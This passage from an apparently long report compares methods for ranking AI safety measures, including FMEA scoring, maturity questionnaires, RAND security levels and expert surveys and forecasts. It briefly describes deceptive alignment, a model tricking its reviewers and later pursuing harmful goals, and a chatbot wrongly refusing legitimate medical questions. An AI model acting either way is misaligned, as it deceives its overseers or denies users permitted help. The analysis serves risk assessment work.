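A missing filter has the highest possible severity but ranks lowest, below one that removes too much. The researchers assumed that a developer would check for filtering before training began and so would probably notice if it was missing. A filter that only half works is more likely and harder to notice, and anyone who rates measures by whether a developer has them could miss it.

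Rismani and colleagues found 22 failure modes in data preparation, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. One they had not seen discussed publicly was that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also delete new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. But the scores are weak evidence, because one researcher led the analysis, spending 10 to 12 hours on each stage, with comments from three co-authors. The team calls the result a proof of concept.

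FMEA examines a system part by part, so it also tends to miss problems in how the parts interact. The same researchers found additional failures with a method that maps how people and components control one another, such as the responsible-AI team giving the product team its filtering requirements too late. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* also warns that FMEA cannot detect complex system-wide failures.

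A medical application had more expert input. The Radiation Planning Assistant automatically outlines organs and tumours on scans and plans radiotherapy. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, asked four language models to suggest failures of this tool that earlier studies had missed. The models produced 190 suggestions, and the team kept 79 after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. Physicists, engineers and software developers then scored these by consensus. The highest number, 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, went to staff skipping a manual quality check because they assumed that someone or something else had done it. Only three failures exceeded 125, a threshold from an earlier study, and all three came from unclear responsibility among staff.

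The language models scored the same 79 failures and gave them an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts. On average, the models rated severity at 7.3 and detection at 5.4, while the experts rated them at 4.1 and 2.8. A fixed threshold such as 125 therefore means little unless the same people, or people with the same training, do the scoring. Ratings also depend on location. Two groups of users in South Africa found the main risks plausible but said their own procedures made several of them unlikely.

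Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used part of the method to sort alerts from an AI agent that processes audit documents. They graded severity but did not have enough information about probability and exposure, which the full method also uses. In 220 runs on synthetic documents, automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings. Rules based on severity sent 243 of them to people and left the rest to automatic tracking. Of those 243, 220 came from a flaw in the simulator, which counted hidden system files as missing documents. The researchers had also planted errors in 100 sets of documents, but the findings from those sets looked the same as those from clean sets because more basic faults in the agent obscured the planted errors. The experiment shows that severity grades can shorten a list of findings, but not that the shorter list contains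 the failures that matter most.

Lack of information is a bigger problem for failures that nobody has seen in practice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through the example of "deceptive alignment", in which a model learns during training to trick its human reviewers and later takes harmful actions in pursuit of its own goals. It rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but above zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and concludes that the resulting score justifies significant investment. Those ratings might translate to 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 or 10 × 3 × 10 = 300. No one has the data to choose between an occurrence rating of 1 and 3, yet the choice could move the failure from the middle of a list to the top.

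### Why multiplying the scores is unsound

A chatbot that occasionally gives out a working procedure for a weapon might score 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection. If the same chatbot often refuses legitimate medical questions, that failure might score 4, 9 and 3. Both failures have a risk priority number of 108, though hardly anyone would consider them equally urgent. In the study by Nair and colleagues, staff not fully understanding their training material (9 × 8 × 1) tied at 72 with staff importing an outdated treatment plan (6 × 2 × 6). Ties are common because the formula can produce only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 72.

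Ties are a symptom of a deeper problem. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011), published in the trade magazine Quality Digest, explains that multiplication assumes the distances between scores mean something, which they do not on an ordinal scale. In the chatbot example, the designers of the severity scale could have labelled its second-worst description 9.5 instead of 9, because the numbers are arbitrary as long as their order stays the same. The weapon failure would then score 9.5 × 3 × 4 = 114 and rank first. If they had made that change to the occurrence scale instead, the refusal failure would score 4 × 9.5 × 3 = 114 and rank first, although neither change adds any information about the chatbot.

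Some scales make the distortion large. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses an occurrence scale that runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. The top score represents a frequency more than 500 times that of the bottom score, but is only ten times as large. If each step on such a scale multiplied the frequency by the same factor, the scores would behave like logarithms, and adding them would be the correct way to combine them.

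*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" but grants that it is well documented and easy to apply. The method has probably survived largely because it is easy to apply. A rough product of the three scores may also do little harm when a team uses it only to decide what to discuss first and then looks at each score separately.

### Alternatives to the product

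The car industry, which did much to spread the risk priority number, has moved away from it. A joint handbook from the quality centre of the German car manufacturers' association and its American counterpart replaced the number with an "action priority" (VDA QMC, 2023). SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced the method into its own FMEA standard (SAE International, 2021). Instead of multiplying its three scores, the team looks them up in a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection (Quality Digest, 2020). Quality Digest compares a failure scoring 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with another scoring 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second can only cause minor annoyance.

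The low weight on detection is also a judgement, and it might suit a car factory better than an AI developer. *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees* ranked the missing exam recording first because it was so hard to notice. A developer worried about slow, inconspicuous misuse spread over many accounts has a similar problem, so it would do better to write a table for its own threat than to borrow one from car makers.

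Other methods avoid the arbitrary step of converting descriptions into numbers. Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, proposed a way to calculate priorities directly from qualitative scales. A simpler rule ranks one failure above another only if it is at least as bad on all three scales and worse on at least one. This rule is sound for ordinal scores, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including the two chatbot failures above.

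A team can legitimately multiply probabilities and losses if it can estimate their real values. Layers of protection analysis, which estimates how often harm gets past a series of independent safeguards, works this way, but the necessary data do not exist for most AI measures. A team can also use the FMEA worksheet without the arithmetic, since the worksheet can still expose a failure that has no control against it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses FMEA to connect ways an AI system can fail with their causes, the signals that would reveal them and the controls that would prevent or limit them. Its examples include technical faults and human conditions, such as unclear escalation paths.

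### Maturity questionnaires

A maturity questionnaire measures how well an organisation carries out a set of practices. Dotan and colleagues based theirs on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has 60 statements under nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". The statements describe checkable actions because companies promise much more than they do. The researchers cite an earlier survey of public disclosures, in which 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy in 2022, but only 2% reported keeping a log of incidents.

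The questionnaire follows three stages: planning and design, data collection and model building, and deployment. An evaluator skips statements that do not apply yet, so a company isn't marked down for failing to monitor a product it hasn't released. The stages determine which statements to assess and do not imply that measures at one stage are stronger than those at another.

Each answer gets a low, medium or high mark on three criteria. Coverage is how much of the topic the company deals with. Robustness is whether the work is regular, systematic and properly staffed and funded, whether it adapts to change, and whether it involves all the main parts of the business. Input diversity is how wide a range of people inside and outside the company contribute. Low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, and the total gives the score:

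| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

A company with full coverage and well-run procedures that consults nobody outside its engineering team gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points and a score of 3. A company that is middling on everything also scores 3. The two companies have quite different needs, so the written evidence is more useful than the score.

Evaluators can then average the scores by type of activity or by subject, such as privacy or security. The averages have the same weakness as other arithmetic on ordinal scores, but comparing them can still be informative. For example, high averages for company-wide policy and low averages for measuring and managing risks suggest that the company mostly hasn't put its policies into practice.

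Dotan and colleagues expect evaluators to differ greatly in how they apply the guidelines. They also chose not to assess whether a company's efforts succeed, partly because the underlying framework includes no such assessment and partly because ideas such as fairness depend on context. A company could therefore score 5 for its evaluation of security problems while running a content filter that is easy to bypass. Evaluators can use the questionnaire to find neglected work, but not to rank measures by strength.

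### Paired indicators and thresholds

Campos and colleagues start from how much protection a developer needs. The developer, or preferably a regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that must not be exceeded. The developer then chooses key risk indicators to track the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, and key control indicators to track the protection, such as the number of successful jailbreaks each month. Each threshold on a risk indicator has a matching threshold on a control indicator, which the protection must meet if the model crosses the risk threshold. If the protection falls short, development stops until it is sufficient.

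The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. In a simplified example with invented figures, a model would bring a 5% yearly chance of a major attack without protection. If the tolerance is 1%, the measures together must stop at least 80% of that risk (1 − 1/5). If a more skilled model raises the unprotected chance to 10%, they must stop at least 90%. Measures that are adequate for one model can therefore be inadequate for a more skilled one.

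Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, the developer must reach level 3 on RAND's security scale. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To establish real links of this kind, they suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points. They acknowledge that connecting capabilities to risks this way is still difficult.

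The control indicator summarizes several measures in one figure. This is convenient for deciding whether protection is good enough, but it doesn't show which measure contributed most. A developer would have to remove or change the measures one at a time to find out.

### RAND's five security levels

The RAND scale in that example grades protection against theft of a model's weights by the strongest attacker that a system can probably resist.

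- Level 1 resists amateurs, as well as experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target. Its measures include multifactor login and access logs.
- Level 2 resists most opportunistic attacks by professionals. The company keeps the weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and brings in outside reviewers.
- Level 3 resists cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders. Authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult.
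- Level 4 resists most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. It adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.
- Level 5 resists top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn this level into detailed requirements.

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and identified 38 methods of attack. The experts scored the feasibility of each method from 1 to 5 for each of the five classes of attacker. RAND then placed each measure against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. For example, if the scores for an attack were 1, 1, 1, 3 and 4, the measure against it would go in level 4. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones.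 After further rounds of consultation, RAND adjusted the levels to account for interactions between measures and the need for a second layer when the first one fails.

This design suits ordinal scores because RAND assigned measures by checking only whether a score was above 1, without adding or multiplying scores. The result is also easy to interpret, because each level corresponds to a type of attacker. However, the scale does not rank measures within a level or show how much safer level 4 is than level 3. Ranking all attackers on a single scale also creates some awkward groupings. Insiders and criminal syndicates share a class because defending against them takes similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

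The levels also apply only to theft. A company could reach level 5 and still offer a chatbot that helps the novice. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) uses the same design for the research ideas behind AI systems, with five levels and 44 methods of attack. These ideas are harder to protect because someone can pass one to an outsider in a brief conversation.

### A ranking that depends on one weight

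The scores in the following table are invented for illustration. The threat is again the novice using a hosted model. Each of the five measures has a score from 1 to 5 for coverage, reliability in ordinary use and resistance to deliberate attack. The last two columns add the three scores, first with equal weights and then with resistance counted twice. Adding ordinal scores treats every step as the same size, so the totals are open to the same objection as risk priority numbers. Weighted totals are still common, including in scorecards for whole companies.

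| Measure | Coverage | Reliability | Resistance | Total, equal weights | Total, resistance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 5 | 5 | 2 | **12** | 14 |
| Content filter | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | **15** |
| Data filtering | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Identity checks | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Usage monitoring | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

With equal weights, refusal training ranks first because it acts wherever the model runs and usually works on blunt requests. Doubling the weight on resistance puts the content filter first, and a weight of 1.5 produces a tie. Changing one score can matter as much as changing a weight, since lowering refusal training's coverage score from 5 to 4 would produce a tie even with equal weights.

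The right weight for resistance depends on the novice, so more precise scores would not settle it. Resistance is fairly unimportant against someone who gives up after one refusal, but it matters a great deal against someone who spends evenings searching forums for jailbreaks. The raters could treat these as two threat scenarios and publish a ranking for each. If they must publish a single list, they should report the first two measures as tied. They can be more confident that both belong above the other three, because that holds under either weight.

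## What expert surveys and forecasts rank highest

A scoring team of three or four people can easily share the same gaps in knowledge, but a survey collects judgements from dozens of experts. In a forecasting study, experts have the harder task of estimating the probability of a stated harm with and without certain measures. Researchers rely on both methods partly because they lack better data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* links uncertainty about how well safeguards work to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods.

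Surveyed experts ranked outside scrutiny and reporting above most changes to the model itself. The forecasts suggest that combining several measures could greatly reduce some risks, but the headline figures do not show how much each measure contributes.

### A survey of 27 measures

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of harm, which they took from the European Union's AI Act:

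- disruption of critical sectors, for example by cyberattack
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, along with other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

The researchers invited 303 people and received 76 complete responses. For each measure and each harm, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the measure "would effectively reduce" the risk. They could also answer "I don't know" or "Not feasible". They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination. Their written reasons came to about 120 pages, which the researchers summarised with some help from an AI model and then checked.

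Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures, chosen for high agreement and for how often respondents included them in their lists of ten. The percentages below combine "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Each range runs from the harm with the least agreement to the harm with the most.

| Measure | Agreement across the four harms |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and security information sharing | 70–91% |
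| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |
| Risk thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% |

The ranking depends on whether measures are ordered by the lowest or highest figure in their ranges. Whistleblower protection ranks third by its lowest figure and last by its highest. Filtering ties for last by its lowest figure but ranks fourth by its highest. A regulator who wants one rule to help against all four harms might prefer whistleblower protection, while a developer worried about a novice seeking a biological weapon has more reason to consider filtering's highest figure.

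Small gaps in the table mean little. Each respondent accounts for about 1.3 percentage points, so the highest figures for incident reporting and third-party audits differ by roughly three people. A random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of 6 to 11 points for figures like these. Uuk and colleagues instead selected respondents for their publications, positions and reputations, so the usual margin does not capture all the uncertainty.

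The researchers single out incident reporting, pre-deployment assessment and third-party audits because each had over 60% agreement for every harm and appeared in over 40% of the chosen sets of ten measures. Whistleblower protection and outside assessment of testing also meet both thresholds, so it is safer to treat all five as the leading group.

### The same measures by stage

Uuk and colleagues did not sort their measures by stage, so the grouping below is this report's. Some measures could reasonably go under a different stage. For instance, researchers can examine a model both before and after its release.

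| Stage | Measures in the survey | Among the eight recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Data curation | None |
| Pre-training | Risk assessment before development; registration of large training runs with a government | None |
| Post-training | Harmlessness training; training against jailbreaks; unlearning | None |
| Pre-release testing | Pre-deployment risk assessment; third-party audits; outside assessment of testing; sharing of safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough) | The first three |
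| Deployment | Staged release; limits on fine-tuning; limits on capabilities such as web browsing; identity checks; bans on high-stakes uses; input and output filtering | Filtering |
| Monitoring after release | Incident reporting; rewards for people who report faults; research access; deeper access for vetted researchers | Incident reporting |
| No single stage | Third-party risk thresholds; governance structures; whistleblower protection; investment in safety relative to capabilities; transparent governance; information security; emergency drills | The first three |

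The list includes three of the four testing measures but none of the six measures from the first three stages. This conflicts with the engineers' order. Ziosi and colleagues' version of that order has data filtering at the top and incident reports at the bottom.

The clash comes partly from the choice of harms. Respondents considered **data curation**, the careful selection of training material, a basic step against bias. Several also thought it had some promise against CBRN risks if developers removed specialised documents. They doubted that it would do much to protect elections or infrastructure, where it is hard to say which documents are dangerous. Some expected models to infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. One thought curation might work better for models of the following two years, which have now passed, than for more advanced ones.

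The survey took place in August 2024, a year before O'Brien and colleagues published their evidence that filtered models resist retraining. That evidence might have raised respondents' ratings for open-weight models, but it would not have resolved their doubts about elections.

**Harmlessness training** covers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that teach a model to avoid unsafe behaviour, including refusal training. Respondents found it useful against biased or abusive language and against unskilled misuse. Many pointed out that determined users can jailbreak the model, and several said the training masks capabilities without removing them.

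**Unlearning** was less well received. Respondents thought the techniques were immature and that fine-tuning might restore what developers had removed. Like data curation, unlearning seemed more promising against specific dangers such as pathogen design than against diffuse ones such as bias. Eight per cent of respondents marked it as not feasible, the second-highest share after identity checks at 9%. It also scored relatively low for effectiveness and seldom appeared in the chosen sets.

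**Filtering inputs and outputs** did best of these four. Respondents thought it suited CBRN and cyber risks because developers can define the harmful content more clearly, but they doubted that a filter could recognise discrimination or a threat to democracy. This probably explains most of the gap between 51% and 84%.

A smaller survey points to the same conclusion. In June 2024, before a workshop at a conference run by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Uuk and colleagues had 15 people rate a longer list of 37 measures by how effective each was likely to be over the next five years. These ratings are closer to judgements of strength than statements of agreement are. The published list appears to be in order of rating, since its first five and last five entries match the measures that Uuk and colleagues name as rated highest and lowest. If so, filtering came 17th, data curation 25th, harmlessness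 training 27th and unlearning 29th.

The conference ratings also show how much a ranking depends on how the measures are grouped. Participants put ethics reviews and dual control, which requires two people to approve critical decisions, among the five weakest measures. Internal audits, chief risk officers and board risk committees seem to have finished 28th, 31st and 32nd. For the main survey, Uuk and colleagues combined all five practices into one entry, "risk-focused governance structures", which ranked in the top eight. The panel and the question had also changed, so the merger may not fully explain the higher rank. But a respondent who believes in only one of the five practices has some reason to agree with the combined entry, so the result doesn't show which practices respondents supported.

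### Why the chosen sets differ from the ratings

Respondents who rate measures one at a time can approve of all 27, but choosing only ten forces them to compare. The value of each measure then depends on the other nine. Suppose a third-party audit would find 60% of a model's dangerous flaws. A second audit that finds the same flaws would be just as strong by itself but would add nothing to the first. A weaker check that finds only 30% of the flaws, all missed by the first audit, would raise the total to 90%.

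Overlap of this kind could explain some of the differences between the two lists. Both forms of access for outside researchers ranked higher individually than in the sets of ten, perhaps because third-party audits already give outsiders some access to the model. Bans on high-stakes uses ranked higher in the sets. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts consider these bans more effective when combined with other measures, which is plausible because a ban is hard to enforce without identity checks.

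The two questions also differed slightly. Respondents first rated each measure separately against each harm, but then chose one set of ten for all systemic risks together, so each person had to decide how much the four harms should count. Someone who worries mainly about weapons and someone who worries mainly about discrimination could give identical ratings and still choose different sets. Uuk and colleagues also suggest that people may have answered inconsistently because the survey was complicated.

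Almost two-thirds of respondents chose third-party audits, clearly more than random picks would produce. If everyone had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the sets. All eight recommended measures appeared in more than 40% of the sets, but with 76 respondents, a share just above 40% is hard to distinguish from chance.

### What agreement leaves out

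The share of experts who agree that a measure works doesn't show how much they expect it to reduce risk. Suppose all experts believe measure A reduces a risk by 5%, while half believe measure B reduces it by 60% and the other half believe B does nothing. If both reductions count as effective, A gets 100% agreement and B gets 50%. Yet the experts' average estimate for B is a 30% reduction, six times their estimate for A. Uuk and colleagues did not define how large a reduction had to be to count as "effectively" reducing a risk, so respondents had to decide for themselves.

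Respondents were asked to suppose that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This assumption makes the measures easier to compare on their merits, but it also sets aside the main weaknesses of the leading ones. In their comments, respondents worried that auditors might lack independence, expertise or standard methods, and that companies assessing their own models would lean towards releasing them. A competent regulator would solve much of that. It would help less with unlearning, because even a conscientious developer may have no reliable way to delete knowledge from a model. The assumption therefore probably favours organisational measures over technical ones.

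A high rating for audits is also partly a rating of the decision to delay or repair a model that fails. Uuk and colleagues write that pre-deployment assessments "would inform deployment decisions", and the entry on risk thresholds requires companies to prepare to halt development and deployment immediately. One conference participant wrote that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and models that fail cannot be deployed.

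Uuk and colleagues report that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but this figure counts everyone who did not choose "Not feasible". An expert who did not choose that option may still doubt that developers can implement the measure well. Only 24 of the 76 respondents commented on feasibility, and some of them expressed doubts about measures with high scores, including risk assessments and audits.

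Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. Roughly 12% of the people invited from industry responded, compared with 27% of academics and 29% of people at non-profit organisations. Only 12 respondents were CBRN specialists, but the published percentages for CBRN risks include ratings from the whole panel, so most of those ratings came from people with other specialities.

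The panel also had to give a single rating to measures whose strength depends on how a developer releases a model. Uuk and colleagues named GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini and Llama 3.1 405B as example models. Anyone can download Llama's parameters, while the other three run on their developers' servers. Many respondents remarked that identity checks, fine-tuning limits and staged release cannot control downloaded copies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) says more generally that a measure's effectiveness may vary with the nature of the model and how the public gets access to it. Some participants asked for more detailed scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, and Uuk and colleagues accept that the lack of them limited the ratings.

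### An earlier survey of what developers should do

Schuett and colleagues had already surveyed experts on safety practices in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with up to 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

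They agreed with nearly everything. On average, 85.2% supported each practice, and a majority supported every practice but one. Seven practices had 98% agreement:

- pre-deployment risk assessment
- evaluation of dangerous capabilities
- third-party model audits
- red teaming
- safety restrictions on how people use a model
- monitoring of deployed systems and their uses
- internal review before publishing research

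Scores this close to the maximum are almost useless for ranking. Pre-deployment assessment averaged 1.9 and third-party audits 1.8, a gap that would disappear if about five of the 51 respondents changed their answer from "strongly" to "somewhat" agree. The lowest scores are more informative. Notifying other companies before releasing a powerful model averaged 0.4. "Avoid capabilities jumps", which says companies should not release models much more capable than any existing one, averaged 0.6 and drew more disagreement than any other statement, at 16.2%.

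Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. People can easily support "third-party audits" before anyone has specified what auditors may inspect, who pays them and what happens if a model fails. The researchers regard the broad agreement as a strength because it gives standard-setters a starting point. Respondents also answered quickly, in a median of 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50.

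Uuk and colleagues criticise this survey for covering AGI in general instead of specific risks, and for collecting only numbers, which leaves the experts' reasoning unknown. A more basic problem for ranking measures by strength is that Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, and an expert may recommend a weak measure because it is cheap, harmless or a useful habit.

Both surveys favour pre-deployment assessment and third-party audits, but the second is not fully independent of the first. Uuk and colleagues cite the earlier survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, including these two, but not for data curation, harmlessness training, unlearning or filtering.

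The earlier survey, by Schuett and colleagues, gives a better idea of what practitioners think. Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), although the researchers found no significant differences on individual practices. Uuk and colleagues worried that having few industry respondents might skew their results towards theoretical or cautious views. Judging by the earlier survey, including more of them might have raised the ratings. However, Schuett and colleagues selected people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so their respondents from AI companies may be more favourable to such measures than the engineers and managers who would have to carry them out.

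### Forecasts with and without safeguards

A forecast can come closer to the definition of strength, because forecasters estimate the size of the risk before and after someone adds a measure. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, they recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. According to TIME, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

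Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then repeated the estimate under different assumptions about AI and about safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these median answers for the experts:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
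| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several expert teams on a virology troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, not the 1.5%. The two are easy to confuse because Williams and colleagues give the 1.5% and the 0.4% close together in their abstract and leave out the 1.25%. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline and the safeguards remove 0.85, which is about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly nine-tenths of the part that AI adds. These are differences between group medians, so they only approximate what any individual expert believed.

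The safeguards combine measures for AI developers with measures for companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. Developers of the most advanced models have to keep the parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaking. Major economies also require the synthesis companies to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious requests. The screening would apply even to a customer who had never used a chatbot.

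The 0.4% forecast covers all these measures combined, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes. In one hypothetical case, screening alone might have lowered the forecast from 1.25% to 0.5%. In another, the measures at AI companies might have achieved nearly all of the reduction without screening. The two cases would lead to opposite decisions about where to spend money. The package doesn't test a whole stage of development either. It combines a decision about how to release a model with protection against jailbreaks (which a developer can build into the model or the surrounding service) and a legal duty on another industry. It contains no data filtering, so the result provides no evidence for or against removing dangerous knowledge before training.

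### How accurate the forecasters were

Most of the experts did not expect an AI model to match the best virology team until after 2030. But by April 2025, a few months after the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, had found that OpenAI's o3 already did. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the risk without safeguards had by then risen to 1.5%.

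A later study found an error in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial before they were known. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The figures below are the shares of novices who completed all three core tasks.

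| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. AI helped much less than most forecasters had expected, and the virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one trial and small groups of forecasters. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys of risk-reduction measures, which also rely on specialists chosen for their subject knowledge rather than their forecasting record.

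The trial also affects estimates of how much safeguards are worth, because a measure that stops a model from helping novices can remove only as much risk as that help would have added. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who took a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did, and at 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. In either case, a safeguard that blocked the same share of requests could remove more risk.

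The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares different speeds of AI progress, not different safeguards. Its panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. In their comments, forecasters argued that rapid progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt.

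This result is compatible with the lukewarm support that Schuett and colleagues found for avoiding jumps in capability. Experts may believe that a slower world would be safer and still doubt that one company could bring it about by holding back a model. The later panel compared two possible worlds and did not estimate the effect of any company's restraint.

### A comparison across 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked a larger group a broader question. Its Delphi study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

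The study covered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The catastrophic level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures specific to AI. They did it again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which both make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

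| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% | 47% |

Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The absolute estimates may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Such a bias would affect the percentage reductions less, since they stay the same if an expert doubles both estimates.

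The reductions do not show how strong any particular measure is. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of pragmatic mitigations short because they feared that details such as a share of national income would distort the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One participant could have pictured better content filters and another an international treaty, and the average would mix the two. The estimates fell more for competition than for weapons, perhaps because experts think competition is easier to control, or because they imagined a more ambitious policy for it. The researchers suggest that reductions may be larger where mitigations are already under way, or where a higher starting figure leaves more room for a fall. Their design cannot separate these explanations.

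The Delphi study therefore does not assess any measure or stage separately. Saeri and colleagues write that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones to implement, or how easily each risk could be reduced.

Participants did rate who was responsible for addressing each risk, and they put developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies at the top. One participant called for the emphasis to fall on "upstream" actors, meaning developers as opposed to the people who use their products. A developer's content filter is upstream in this sense even though it operates only after release, so the comment does not show support for measures early in a model's development, such as data filtering. The responsibility score also combines an actor's obligation to act, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so readers can infer little from it about what the actor should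 do.

In their comments, the experts attributed the persistence of several risks to structural causes. For example, the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which can concentrate power further. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards on a model cannot resolve such problems, which need competition policy, labour protections and changes in governance. A ranking limited to technical measures at the stages of model development would therefore leave out the measures that might matter most for these risks.

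Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on the effectiveness and tractability of mitigations. To isolate the effect of one measure, participants would have to estimate the same risk with a stated package of measures and again with that measure removed. Nobody could check such estimates for rare disasters by waiting. If removing a content filter raised the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.4% to 0.5%, there would be one additional epidemic every thousand years on average. Forecasts of results that researchers can observe within months, such as how many novices complete a laboratory task with and without a filter, would at least show whose judgement deserves more weight.

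## What controlled tests show at each stage

In a controlled test, researchers try to defeat a measure under known conditions and record how often they succeed or how much effort it takes. Surveys and forecasts instead collect judgements about measures. Controlled tests now exist for most of the stages at which developers act, but few cover more than one stage.

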